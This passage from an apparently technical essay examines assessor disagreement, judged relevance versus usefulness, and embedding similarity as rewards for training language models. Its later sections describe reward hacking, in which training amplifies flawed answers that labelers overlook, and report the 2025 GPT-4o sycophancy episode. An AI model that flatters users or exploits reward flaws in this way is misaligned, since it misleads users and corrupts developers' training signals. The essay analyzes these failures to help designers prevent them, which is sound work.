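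Annotators also disagreed about "Do goldfish grow". Nine passages across the collection went from the lowest grade to the highest, in some cases because of a pronoun. A passage might give the answer but call the fish "it" or "they". Some annotators filled in the missing word from the question, while others held that a passage has to make sense by itself. They would have disagreed in the same way about Answer E, which says "these pets". A labeling guide for AI answers can settle this in one line, since the person who asked always knows the question.

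There is less evidence than one might expect that writing the narrative down in advance reduces disagreement. Parry and colleagues chose three questions on which agreement had been low, middling and high. For each question, they gave half the annotators one fixed narrative and the other half another. Agreement was much higher on the middling question than on the low-agreement one, and roughly the same on the middling and high-agreement ones. This compares different questions, not the same question with and without a narrative, so it can't show how much a narrative helps. Parry and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of the question's wording matters most, whatever the narrative. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* also cites a finding that more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors.

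Narratives still seem worth writing, mainly for cases like dysarthria, where two people would otherwise interpret the question differently. They are less likely to help with the airport case, which needs a rule for each grade.

Some disagreement arises because people get tired, skim or change their minds, not because they interpret things differently. In a 1964 study that Saracevic describes, 46 technical professionals judged which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then did so again a month later. Those who read the full documents were only 54% consistent with themselves. In legal searches, a review of labels that participants had appealed found that most of the errors were simply failures to follow the guidelines, though participants had appealed only the labels they thought were clearly wrong.

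### Why the rankings hold steady

To test how much a ranking of systems depends on the assessors, researchers build many label sets from the real ones. For each question, they pick one of its assessors at random and use that person's labels. TREC might have produced any of these sets if it had assigned its assessors differently. Researchers score and rank every system with one set, then repeat with another. Three assessors and 43 questions allow 3^43 sets, or about 3 × 10^20, so researchers sample several thousand. Tau measures how much the whole ranking changes, and a count of swaps shows which pairs of systems are too close to rank reliably. NIST used the same method for a question-answering test, and its *Judgment Sets ("Qrels")* reports a sample of about 100,000 of the 3^198 possible sets.

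Rankings are stable partly because systems' scores tend to rise and fall together. A strict assessor lowers every system's score on a question and a lenient one raises it, so the order stays the same. Some disagreements happen to favor one system over another, but averaging over questions reduces their effect.

Averaging over more questions makes assessor disagreement less likely to reverse the ranking of two systems, even if the assessors disagree just as much on each question. Suppose, for illustration, that system X is truly better than system Y by 0.05 per question, and the choice of assessor shifts the gap on any single question by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.15. Y would come out ahead 37% of the time on one question, 19% of the time over seven questions, and only 1.4% of the time over 43, because averaging divides this standard deviation by the square root of the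 number of questions.

The published results fit this pattern. The one study in Saracevic's list that failed to get a consistent order for its two search techniques used only seven queries. Urbano and colleagues saw a similar effect within questions, where rankings depended more on who supplied the labels when the score used fewer of them. At a university in Madrid, they had two people judge each of 17 topics (undergraduates for every topic but one), with an average overlap of 0.42. They used the labels to rank 24 search engines that the students had built. The average tau between rankings from different label sets was 0.926 for nDCG over the first 100 results, 0.868 for precision over the first ten, and 0.739 for a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant document. For that last measure, the worst pair of label sets gave 0.464.

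Averaging works only if the errors don't favor particular systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* tested this with two simulations. In one, labels flipped at random at the rate seen among real assessors. In the other, the chance of a flip also depended on how highly the search systems had ranked the document, as it does in reality. The second simulation changed the system rankings more, even though it predicted the systems' actual scores better. This is probably because similar systems rank the same documents highly, so these flips help or hurt them as a group.

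The direction of assessors' errors also matters. The same paper cites simulations by Ben Carterette and Ian Soboroff in which system rankings stayed stable with "conservative" assessors, who accept too few documents as relevant, but were disrupted by "liberal" ones, who accept too many.

### People scored as search engines

Disagreement also limits how high a score can meaningfully be. Researchers can score one assessor's labels as if they were a search engine's output, using another assessor's labels as the answer key. In the table of 100 answers, the second assessor accepted 30, including 20 that the first also accepted, so the second assessor's precision is 0.67. The first assessor accepted 35 in total, so the second's recall (the share of relevant items found) is 20 out of 35, or 0.57. From results like these, Voorhees put the practical upper limit for a search system at about 65% precision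 at 65% recall. The judgments from Madrid reached almost exactly that level.

Parry and colleagues did the same for the Deep Learning questions, sorting the passages by the average of the two new annotators' grades and scoring that order against the original labels. Its nDCG@10 was 0.81, give or take 0.05. The reported scores for the strongest rerankers were 0.78 to 0.80, so this measure can no longer distinguish them from people on this collection. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 may be fitting the original assessors' particular opinions.

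However, a score slightly above the 0.81 limit could reflect a better estimate of what people in general think. Averaging two annotators' grades worked better than taking the lower grade, which gave 0.76, or the higher one, which gave 0.79. Averaging ten annotators might come even closer to the original labels, because more of the random errors would cancel. The language-model rankers also still had room to improve at finding everything relevant. Among the judged passages, the annotators' ranking had 86% of the relevant ones in its first 100 places, compared with 67% for the best language-model rankers.

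### From ranking systems to rewarding answers

Rewards are largely robust in the same way when assessors disagree at random. Suppose each assessor gives the wrong yes/no label 20% of the time, independently of the others. Relevant answers then get a "yes" 80% of the time and irrelevant ones 20% of the time. A reward model trained on enough such labels will still score the relevant answers higher.

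The errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.6. This doesn't change a search ranking, but in training, cutting every gap to 60% has the same effect as multiplying β, the weight on the drift penalty, by 1.67. The policy will therefore learn less from the same labels unless the developer adjusts for it.

Demeester and colleagues measure this loss using a small set of answers labeled by two assessors. They treat a label as a prediction of whether a random user would find the text relevant. In the table of 100 answers, the second assessor accepts 20 of the 35 answers that the first labeled "relevant" (57%) and 10 of the 65 that the first labeled "not relevant" (15%). On this view, the two labels count as 0.57 and 0.15 instead of 1 and 0. With several grades, the method estimates each grade's value from data instead of using the conventional gains of 7, 3, 1 and 0. It assumes that assessors can put themselves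 in the users' position, at least on average.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that all assessors share. If everyone who reads answer C believes its claim that "No, goldfish do not grow", then every label for it is wrong. Agreement statistics can't detect this, because two assessors who make the same mistake agree with each other, which raises their kappa. Labels from a single LLM judge have the same problem, since the judge's mistakes affect all of them.

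A shared error of this kind does limited damage in a search test if it's rare, but rarity offers little protection in training. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers has a flaw that every assessor overlooks, and the reward model scores these answers 1 point above all the others, which tie. The flaw raises the starting model's average reward by only 0.001. Suppose training then maximizes average reward minus β times drift. The policy that does this best multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds of a flawed answer rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which takes flawed answers from 0.1% of the total to 96%.

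Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and a developer would probably notice a habit this common. But the example shows why evidence from search tests doesn't carry over to training. Those tests measure how an error affects a fixed set of systems, whereas a policy changes during training. If the error were instead random, adding a point as often as it subtracted one, there would be no consistent habit to reinforce.

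Random errors in labels can also become systematic errors in a reward model. The model may be trained on only one labeled example of some unusual kind of answer. If the assessor mislabeled it, no other labels correct the mistake, and the model may repeat it for every similar answer the policy writes. Random errors tend to average out for common kinds of answer, but a policy in training tends to move toward uncommon ones.

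This makes overly generous labels more dangerous than overly strict ones, though for a different reason than in the simulations of liberal assessors. If a reward model wrongly rejects one phrasing of a good answer, the policy can usually find another, but if it wrongly accepts an empty answer, the policy can earn reward without giving a useful one. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees similarly prefers a small, fair set of labels for test collections to a larger one that may be biased. The case for that preference is stronger when the labels are used as a reward, because training amplifies their bias.

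The shifts that Parry and colleagues saw among language-model rankers are a mild warning along these lines. Nobody trained those rankers directly on the 43 test questions. If their scores still depend partly on the original assessors' habits, then choosing models by their results on a popular benchmark was enough to fit them to it. Training a policy on a score selects for that score far more directly. The shifts have other possible explanations, so they are a reason to check a reward against fresh assessors but don't show how large the problem is.

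### Agreement in AI preference data

The labels behind most reward models are choices between two answers, and people disagree about those too. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group agreed about 77% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

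Two people flipping coins would agree on half of all pairs, which is partly why these percentages look better than overlaps of 0.3 or 0.4. If each position in the pair wins equally often, agreement of 63%, 73% and 77% corresponds to kappas of 0.26, 0.46 and 0.54, roughly the range for yes/no relevance labels.

A reward model can predict people's choices with more than 73% accuracy, even though labelers agree with one another only 73% of the time. That figure is a soft limit for the same reason that 0.81 is one for rankers. Suppose each pair has one answer that most people prefer, and each labeler independently picks it with probability *p*. Two labelers agree when both pick it or both miss it, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 73% of the time, *p* is about 0.84. A reward model that always chose the majority's favorite would then match individual labelers 84%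 of the time, so a model that scores 78% may still have room to improve.

The calculation assumes that labelers who depart from the majority have made a mistake, but often they haven't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in preference datasets by cause. Besides outright errors, the causes include unclear requests, different tastes in style, and different views on when a model should refuse. Most of the disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that they are noise.

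Of these, unclear requests cause the most trouble for an on-topic reward, because they bring back the dysarthria problem. If half the labelers have the worried sibling in mind and half the medical reader, an answer written for either one wins about half its comparisons, and the reward model learns to score the two equally. A long answer that covers both needs could beat them both, so the policy would learn to hedge when it might have done better to ask who wants to know. With one label per pair, the developer sees only that the two kinds of answer win about equally often. If several people labeled a sample of the pairs and wrote down what they took the question to mean, the developer could tell whether they disagreed about the answers or about the question.

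## Checking judged relevance against usefulness to the person asking

Assessors who agree on every label can still be wrong about what helps the person who asked. To check, researchers either ask that person to rate each text or measure how well that person then does the task. The results seem to conflict because they depend on who did the judging and what the task was.

### Outside labels against searchers' own ratings

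The best-known comparison is a laboratory study by Mao, Liu and colleagues, *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (2016). People carried out search tasks, rated how useful each page they opened had been, and reported how satisfied they were. Outside assessors labeled the pages for relevance. A version of the data used in later work covers 25 searchers, nine tasks and 1,512 opened pages.

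The correlation between the outsiders' relevance labels and the searchers' usefulness ratings was only 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring it shows that about 11% of the variation in one goes along with variation in the other. Measures built from the usefulness ratings also tracked satisfaction better than measures built from the relevance labels.

The figure probably understates how well relevance predicts usefulness across all search results. People mostly open pages that already look relevant, so the data leave out many plainly off-topic results that both assessors and searchers would have rejected.

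A bigger problem with interpreting the 0.33 is that the two sets of labels came from different people as well as different questions, so either difference could explain the gap. *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments* (Jiang, He and Allan, 2017) separated the two by having searchers supply both labels. Twenty-eight students each spent ten minutes on each of four tasks and rated every page for usefulness as they left it. After each session, they returned to the pages, graded them for relevance on a TREC scale and rated their usefulness again. Across 727 pages, the correlation between relevance and the second usefulness rating was 0.83.

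Jiang and colleagues suggest that the low figure from 2016 may mostly reflect who did the judging. The 0.83 is probably somewhat inflated, since people who rate a page twice in one sitting tend to keep their answers consistent. The relevance grades correlated at only 0.63 with the usefulness ratings given during the search. But those earlier ratings correlated at only 0.72 with the same person's later ones, so 0.63 is not much lower than one could expect. On this evidence, who judges a page affects the rating more than whether they are asked about relevance or usefulness.

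The choice between relevance and usefulness labels matters for some purposes. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict how well searchers thought they had met their goal. Facts about the person, the task and the session explained 11% of the variation. Adding relevance grades raised this to 18%, while adding usefulness ratings instead raised it to 36%. For predicting satisfaction, the two kinds of label did about equally well, at 23% and 25%.

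### Telling outsiders more about the asker

Showing outside assessors more of the search brought their labels only slightly closer to the searchers' own ratings. The 2016 study found that assessors could label usefulness when they had this context. In a later reanalysis, *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the correlation with the searchers' ratings on 651 of the pages was 0.32 for outside relevance labels and 0.35 for outside usefulness labels.

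Wang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the task, the pages the searcher had opened and a record of the searcher's behavior, including the time spent on each page. The model first picked out any "very useful" pages, then any "fairly useful" ones among the rest, then any "somewhat useful" ones. It did each step five times with the pages in different orders, and the majority result counted. The correlation between its ratings and the searchers' was 0.38, slightly higher than for the human outsiders. On two other collections, it was 0.35 and 0.43.

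Wang and colleagues describe the model's judgments as accurate, which seems too strong for a method that explains about 14% of the variation. The labels do have practical value. On one of the other collections, usefulness labels from the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved predictions of satisfaction more than relevance labels from either the model or people. But the method relies partly on how long somebody read a page, and that information isn't available for an answer a policy has just written.

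There may also be a limit to how well any outsider can judge usefulness, because knowing the task doesn't seem to tell an assessor everything about the person doing it. When Jiang and colleagues gave different searchers the same task, two searchers' usefulness ratings of the same page differed by an average of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

### Do better-scoring systems help people finish tasks?

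Ratings are still opinions, whereas *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) measured what searchers accomplished. A batch evaluation scores a system against stored judgments, without anyone using it to search. The researchers chose a ranking formula that beat a simple baseline by 81% on 14 older TREC topics, then had 12 librarians and 12 graduate students search with both systems, giving each person 20 minutes for each of six new topics. One topic asked which countries import Cuban sugar, and searchers were scored on the share of the known countries they found.

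On average, people found 39% of the known answers with the better formula and 33% with the baseline. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar topic. On a topic about declining birth rates, the formula's batch score was more than four times the baseline's, yet searchers did no better with it.

Hersh and colleagues' own follow-up weakens their conclusion that batch and user evaluations give different results. When they scored both systems on the six new topics, the batch advantage had shrunk from 81% to 18%, the same as the searchers' advantage. Six topics are too few to tell a real gain of that size from luck. Searches that found more of the relevant documents also found more of the answers, so judged relevance was clearly of some use to searchers.

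Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, gave people result lists of controlled quality and timed how long they took to find one relevant document. Lists with higher mean average precision did not make people significantly faster. The way average precision is calculated partly explains this. It takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages these values over all the relevant documents. If there are two, ranking them first and second scores (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, while ranking them first and tenth scores (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Someone who needs only one document will do equally well with either list.

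Later experiments support this explanation. When researchers scored systems only on the top-ranked document, the scores did predict how well people searched. The effect of marginally relevant documents on searchers was hard to distinguish from that of irrelevant ones, which is a good reason to put the Deep Learning track's yes/no cutoff above "Related". Tunkelang (2008), in *A Utilitarian View of IR Evaluation*, concludes more generally that practical uses should determine the measure. Tunkelang thinks one neglected use is a search that should return no documents.

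The strongest positive result for relevance labels comes from a 2007 Google study by Huffman and Hochster, reviewed in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013). The relevance of the top three results correlated at 0.73 with people's satisfaction at the end of a session. This is compatible with the 0.33 correlation for single pages, because a session score averages over several results and satisfaction is a broader measure. Individual sessions still varied a lot. For all but about 14 points on the study's graph, some other point had higher relevance and lower satisfaction.

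People also compensate for poor search results. In an experiment with deliberately degraded systems, searchers changed how they searched and succeeded as often as people using the standard system. Relevance matters more for an AI answer than this result suggests, because someone given a single answer can't skip a bad one as they could in a list of ten links. They have to notice that it is bad and ask again.

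### Why a relevant text may not help

One reason a relevant page may not be useful is that the asker already knows what it says. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, ratings of how much new information a page gave correlated more strongly with usefulness during the search (0.67) than with relevance (0.46). Asking people about their general expertise doesn't seem to capture this, because a person can know little about a subject and still have read the one fact on the page. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Predicting Usefulness Judgment in Web Search*, asked 28 students how much they knew about each topic before they searched, and the answers had practically no correlation with how useful they found the pages.

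Searchers have often read the same information a few minutes earlier. The 2017 study covered 166 sessions in which students gathered material to answer questions such as which cancer treatments are most common. The more pages they had already opened, the less useful they found the next one (a correlation of −0.21). Usefulness first rose and then fell with a page's similarity to the closest match among the pages already visited. Pages unlike any seen before were often off the subject, while very similar ones repeated what the students had already read.

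Pages opened late in the task may be less useful because they repeat earlier ones, because the student has nearly finished, or because people open the most promising results first, and these causes are hard to separate.

*Pretrained Language Model based Web Search Ranking* (2023) cites work by Emine Yilmaz and colleagues, who argued that evaluations should consider the effort of finding the relevant information as well as relevance. Assessors are likely to underestimate that effort, because they can stop reading once they have enough for a label. Mao and colleagues cite another experiment in which the best cutoff for predicting that an assessor would call a page relevant was 38 seconds on the page, compared with 87 seconds for predicting that the user would find it helpful.

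However, a reward designer shouldn't simply penalize effort. Jiang and colleagues found that people reported slightly more effort on the pages they found useful, presumably because those pages were worth reading. It is better to ask how easy a page was to follow, because searchers whose clearest page was easier to follow felt more successful and less frustrated.

The evidence on trust is weaker. Searchers found trustworthy pages more useful, but ratings of trustworthiness did not help predict any of the six measures of how a session went. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because Google's top results were already mostly reliable. That explanation wouldn't apply to a policy in training, which can write a false answer as fluently as a true one. A trust rating also doesn't measure whether the reader's trust is justified.

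The 2017 study also found that the cosine similarity between a page and the search query correlated only weakly with usefulness, at 0.06. Similarity to the answer the student eventually wrote had a higher correlation, 0.34, but this may be partly because students borrowed wording from the pages they found useful. These scores probably compared words rather than modern embeddings, and they covered only pages people had chosen to open, so the results don't settle how well embedding scores work.

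### When a language model reads the text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages and a language model reads them before it answers. The model is now the reader, which makes usefulness much easier to measure because researchers can run it with and without a passage. A simple measure is

utility = P(correct answer with the passage) − P(correct answer without it).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts. A passage containing the answer raises this to 95%, so the passage's utility, measured as the change in accuracy, is 0.35. For another model that already answers correctly 95% of the time, the same passage may have a utility of zero, though it is just as relevant. A passage on the same subject that lowers the first model's accuracy to 45% has a utility of −0.15.

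Negative values occur in practice. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues found that passages a search system ranked highly but that did not contain the answer made models less accurate. The Deep Learning track would typically call such passages "Related". They mostly waste a person's time, but a model may take a wrong name or date from them. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), by Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, measures this effect by telling a model to decline to answer if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The less likely the model is to decline, the more distracting the passage.

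A passage can also be relevant by any ordinary standard and still mislead, and its relevance label won't show the problem. The track's assessors judged the passage claiming that a goldfish grows to the depth of its water to be relevant. If somebody asks whether a shallow tank will keep a goldfish small, a model that relies on this passage will answer yes.

Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method for retrieval-augmented generation that replaced "relevant" with "useful" in the prompt to an LLM judge. Changing the word isn't enough, because the judge still has to guess what another model knows and how easily it is misled. Running that model with the passage is slower but shows whether the passage helps, at least where a program can check the answer. The result applies only to that model, though, and may change when the developer updates the model or adds other passages.

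### Rewarding user ratings directly

If relevance labels are a poor guide to what people find useful, a developer could train on users' ratings instead. The person asking would then judge the answer in place of an outsider, and the human studies suggest that relying on outsiders is the largest source of error. Users also have real needs, whereas most of the experiments used students on assigned tasks.

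But ratings given in the moment are also a proxy, because they record how an answer seemed before the person had acted on it. Hersh and colleagues asked their searchers how satisfied they were with the results, and satisfaction was not significantly associated with how many answers they had found. Confidence was, so self-reports have some value. Searchers who were more familiar with a topic found fewer answers, perhaps because they stopped looking too early. People can also be satisfied after failing or unsatisfied after succeeding, the two mismatches that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) named in the title of their paper, *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*.

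For training, the worse of the two is when users are satisfied with an answer that failed them. Suppose 80% of users approve of a false answer that agrees with them, while 60% approve of a polite correction. If the reward is the approval rate and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model gave that answer 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 45% of the time, even though most users also approved of the correction.

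OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users and endorsed what they said. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

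Offline evaluations and tests with a small share of users looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. Because several changes went out together, it's unclear how much harm the ratings did alone. Still, the episode shows that a model trained on users' immediate reactions can pass a test based on those same reactions.

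### What to record

A developer can measure the gap between judged relevance and usefulness to the asker on a sample of answers. Both the asker and an outside assessor should label each answer for relevance and for usefulness, so that differences between the judges aren't confused with differences between the two qualities. Where possible, the developer should also check the result of the task, for example by asking the asker a factual question before and after they read the answer.

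| Labels to compare | What a low correlation suggests |
|---|---|
| Outsider's relevance and asker's relevance | The outsider misunderstood the need |
| Asker's relevance and asker's usefulness | Relevance is the wrong criterion |
| Asker's usefulness and task result | The asker misjudged the answer |

The asker should give the two labels at different times, so that the second isn't just a copy of the first. Two hundred answers would be enough to detect a large gap, since a correlation of 0.33 would then have a margin of error of about 0.12.

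Each record should also include the circumstances that a relevance label leaves out: the task, how far the person had got with it, which answers they had already seen and how long they spent on this one. A few short questions cover the rest. Jiang and colleagues asked "How much new information did you get from this web page?", along with similar questions about how easy the page was to follow and how trustworthy it was. For a language model, the record should name the model and version and include its answers with and without the passage.

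The most valuable records are those where the relevance judgment doesn't match the task result, such as when every assessor judged an answer relevant but it left the asker believing something false. A developer should keep some of these records out of the training data and use them to test candidate rewards. If a reward scores the misleading answers highly, training on it will probably produce more of them.

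## Scoring answers by embedding similarity

Embedding similarity probably takes the least labor and compute of the candidate rewards, because it needs no human labels and no large model to read each answer. Whether it can distinguish helpful answers from misleading ones depends mostly on which differences between texts the embedding model learned to represent.

### How an embedding model learns what is close

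An embedding model usually starts out as a language model and then trains on questions with matching and non-matching passages. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use a typical recipe. Each question comes with one relevant passage and seven that don't match. The model embeds all nine texts, and the training program computes the similarity between the question and each passage. It then converts the eight similarities into shares that add up to 1. The matching passage's share is

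e^(*s*₁/τ) / (e^(*s*₁/τ) + e^(*s*₂/τ) + … + e^(*s*₈/τ)),

where *s*₁ is the similarity of the matching passage, *s*₂ to *s*₈ are the other similarities, and τ is a constant called the temperature, here 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters to make this share larger.

If all eight passages are equally similar to the question, the matching passage gets a share of 12.5%. If the match scores 0.70 and the others 0.65, its share is 95.5%. With a gap of 0.10, its share is above 99.9%, and further training can barely increase it.

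Training therefore rewards the model for scoring the match a little higher than the other passages. Those passages are usually about something else, or about the same subject without giving the answer. They rarely include a copy of the matching passage with one fact changed, so the model gets little training in telling a true answer from a false one. Reward models are trained with the same kind of formula, using one preferred answer and one rejected answer instead of the eight passages. But people can reject an answer because it is false, which gives the reward model at least a chance to learn the difference.

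Similarity scores also depend on which pairs of texts the embedding model was trained to match. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to put paraphrases close together won't necessarily put a question close to its correct answer, because the two are worded so differently.

Once the model is trained, computing the similarity of two texts is simple. Multiply the two embeddings number by number, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the lengths of both embeddings:

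cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Many models scale every embedding to length 1. These are called unit vectors, and for them the cosine is just the dot product.

### Question similarity and reference similarity

A developer can compare an answer with the question (question similarity) or with a reference answer written in advance (reference similarity), and the two scores fail in different ways.

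Suppose an embedding had only three numbers. The first stands for the subject, the second for whether the text asks something, and the third for which answer it gives. The question "do goldfish grow" is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Answers A, B and C from the goldfish set might then look like this, with B also serving as the reference:

| Answer | Embedding | Question similarity | Reference similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
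| A, restates the question | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| B, correct | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| C, false | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0.28 |

All of these embeddings have length 1. B's similarity to the question is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.64. C's is the same, because B and C differ only in the position where the question has a zero. The restatement gets the maximum score of 1.

Reference similarity ranks the three answers better, with the correct one first and the false one last. This is partly because the example uses a separate, large number to represent the fact. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning. A real model would also give the question and its restatement slightly different embeddings. We would need to measure how far the pattern holds in practice.

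### Restated questions and buried answers

Restating the question gives a passage a clear advantage in search. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) pasted the question three times at the start of unrelated passages. Five embedding models then ranked those passages in the top five of the whole collection in 34% to 47% of cases.

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested which features of a passage raise its score. They took facts with a known subject and object, such as a video game and its publisher, and turned each into a question. They built pairs of passages that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 questions. The embedding models gave higher scores to passages that were short, put the key sentence first, repeated the subject's name, and spelled it exactly as in the question.

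When a passage without the answer combined several of these features, it almost always scored higher than a passage with the answer. One question was who published *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The foil, which lacked the answer, gave the game's title twice and said it had received mixed reviews. The other passage named the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrieval models scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of such pairs. When the researchers added a false answer to the foil, the models scored it higher than the passage with the true answer in every case.

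The test is deliberately unfair, since few people would enjoy the Nigerian passage either. In a fairer comparison, where the passages were otherwise similar and the key sentence came first, the best models scored the passage with the answer higher. Contriever, an older model trained without labeled questions, did not. So training on real questions makes models somewhat sensitive to whether a passage contains the answer, but not enough to outweigh wording and layout.

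If the same biases apply to the goldfish answers, A and C should score well because they are short and use the question's words. D should score lower because it is long, and E because it shares no words with the question, even though it is as correct as B.

### Negation

Negation is a particularly clean test because a single word can reverse the meaning and leave nearly everything else unchanged. *NevIR* (2023) introduced the standard benchmark. Each test has two questions that differ by a negation and two documents, each of which fits one of the questions. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Guessing would pass 25% of the time, but a model that ignores the negation always fails, because it ranks the documents the same way both times and gets one question wrong.

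In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), four embedding models scored between 8% and 41% on negation. The model that handled negation best scored lowest of the four on a general search benchmark, which hints at a trade-off between the two. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues reran the NevIR benchmark with newer systems and found that only models that read the question and document together performed reasonably well.

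The newest test is larger and closer to the problem of scoring answers, because it puts the negation in the document. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit about 63,000 documents so that each contradicted a claim it had supported. For example, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count would return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. The researchers then compared the original and edited documents' scores for the same search topic.

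| Method | Prefers original, edits under 2% of the text | Prefers original, all edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58% | 56% |
| Jina v5 (small) | 56% | 52% |
| BM25 | 84% | 69% |

The typical gap between the two scores was about 0.01 for both Qwen3 and Jina, which are recent embedding models. BM25 is a decades-old formula that counts the words a question and a document share. It can't detect a contradiction, so its better result presumably comes from edits that removed words from the search topic. It would have little basis for distinguishing answers B and C, which share the same words with the question.

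When two people checked a sample of 120 edited pairs, one judged 90% of the contradictions genuine and the other 78%. Pairs without a genuine contradiction would pull the results toward 50%, but they would do the same to BM25's results.

The near-ties are defensible in a search engine. Both documents are about the same subject, so scoring them the same is correct under topical relevance, and someone researching a disputed claim may want to see both sides. In a reward, near-ties don't interfere with keeping answers on topic, but they give the policy no incentive to produce a true answer rather than its opposite.

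Some correction is possible after training. *NSFL* (2026) scores a document against both the negated question and the same question without the negation, then doubles the first score and subtracts the second. This amplifies the small difference the negation made, and it raised results on the NevIR pairs by 19% to 25%. Using the method requires knowing which question contains a negation and having the version without it, so it wouldn't help with a false answer to an ordinary question.

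### False near-copies of a reference

Reference similarity should be better at catching false answers, since the reference contains the right fact. The measurements are mixed, apparently because there are different kinds of wrong answers.

Embedding similarity does badly when the false answer imitates the reference. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, built test cases from an original text, a copy with one fact altered, and a faithful rewrite in different words. In one case, the original describes charged particles near a magnesium surface, the altered copy says beryllium, and the rewrite keeps magnesium in a much wordier sentence. With a small embedding model, the average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. The model scored the false text higher in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

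In the three-number example, a true and a false answer would have a similarity of 0.992 if the number for the fact were about 0.06 instead of 0.6. The embedding contains the fact, but the wording affects the similarity far more.

The rewrites averaged nearly five times the length of the originals, which made the test harder. But length doesn't fully explain the result, because the false copy still led by 0.12 on average in the quarter of cases with the least padding.

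Other models show the same weakness. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) took correct answers and swapped the key fact, for instance crediting Alfred Wallace with *The Origin of Species*. The altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91 to the correct ones. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.98 to the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing "may be available" to "may very well be available".

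Reference similarity sometimes works well on mistakes that models make themselves. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared language models' answers to medical questions with the answer key. Answers that an LLM judge marked correct had an average similarity of 0.695 to the key, compared with 0.284 for those marked incorrect. But *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found much less separation for short biographies of researchers. Responses that showed real knowledge of the person averaged 0.88, and the rest, some of which were entirely made up, averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

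This is probably because a wrong medical answer often names a different condition and so uses different words. Correct answers contained 71% of the key's words on average, and incorrect ones only 21%. But an invented biography of a computer scientist is still about computer science. Reference similarity detects only mistakes that change what the text is about. Results from Adeola's small model fit this too. In a standard set of short sentence pairs, where contradictory sentences often describe different scenes, the model gave contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for pairs in which one sentence followed from the other.

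After Adeola retrained the model to rank the faithful rewrite above the altered copy, it did so in 29% of cases, up from 0.4%. But it became worse at finding texts with the same content in a large pool, and the share of correct texts among its top results fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. It also began to give lower scores to texts that left anything out, so a short correct answer would score lower against a detailed reference.

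Adeola's results on news summaries perhaps show most clearly what an ordinary embedding measures. Before the retraining, similarity between a summary and its source correlated at 0.41 with experts' ratings of the summary's relevance, but at only 0.21 with their ratings of its factual consistency.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Even when similarity ranks texts sensibly, its value can be hard to interpret. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that the value is arbitrary for some simple recommendation models. These models learn an embedding for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

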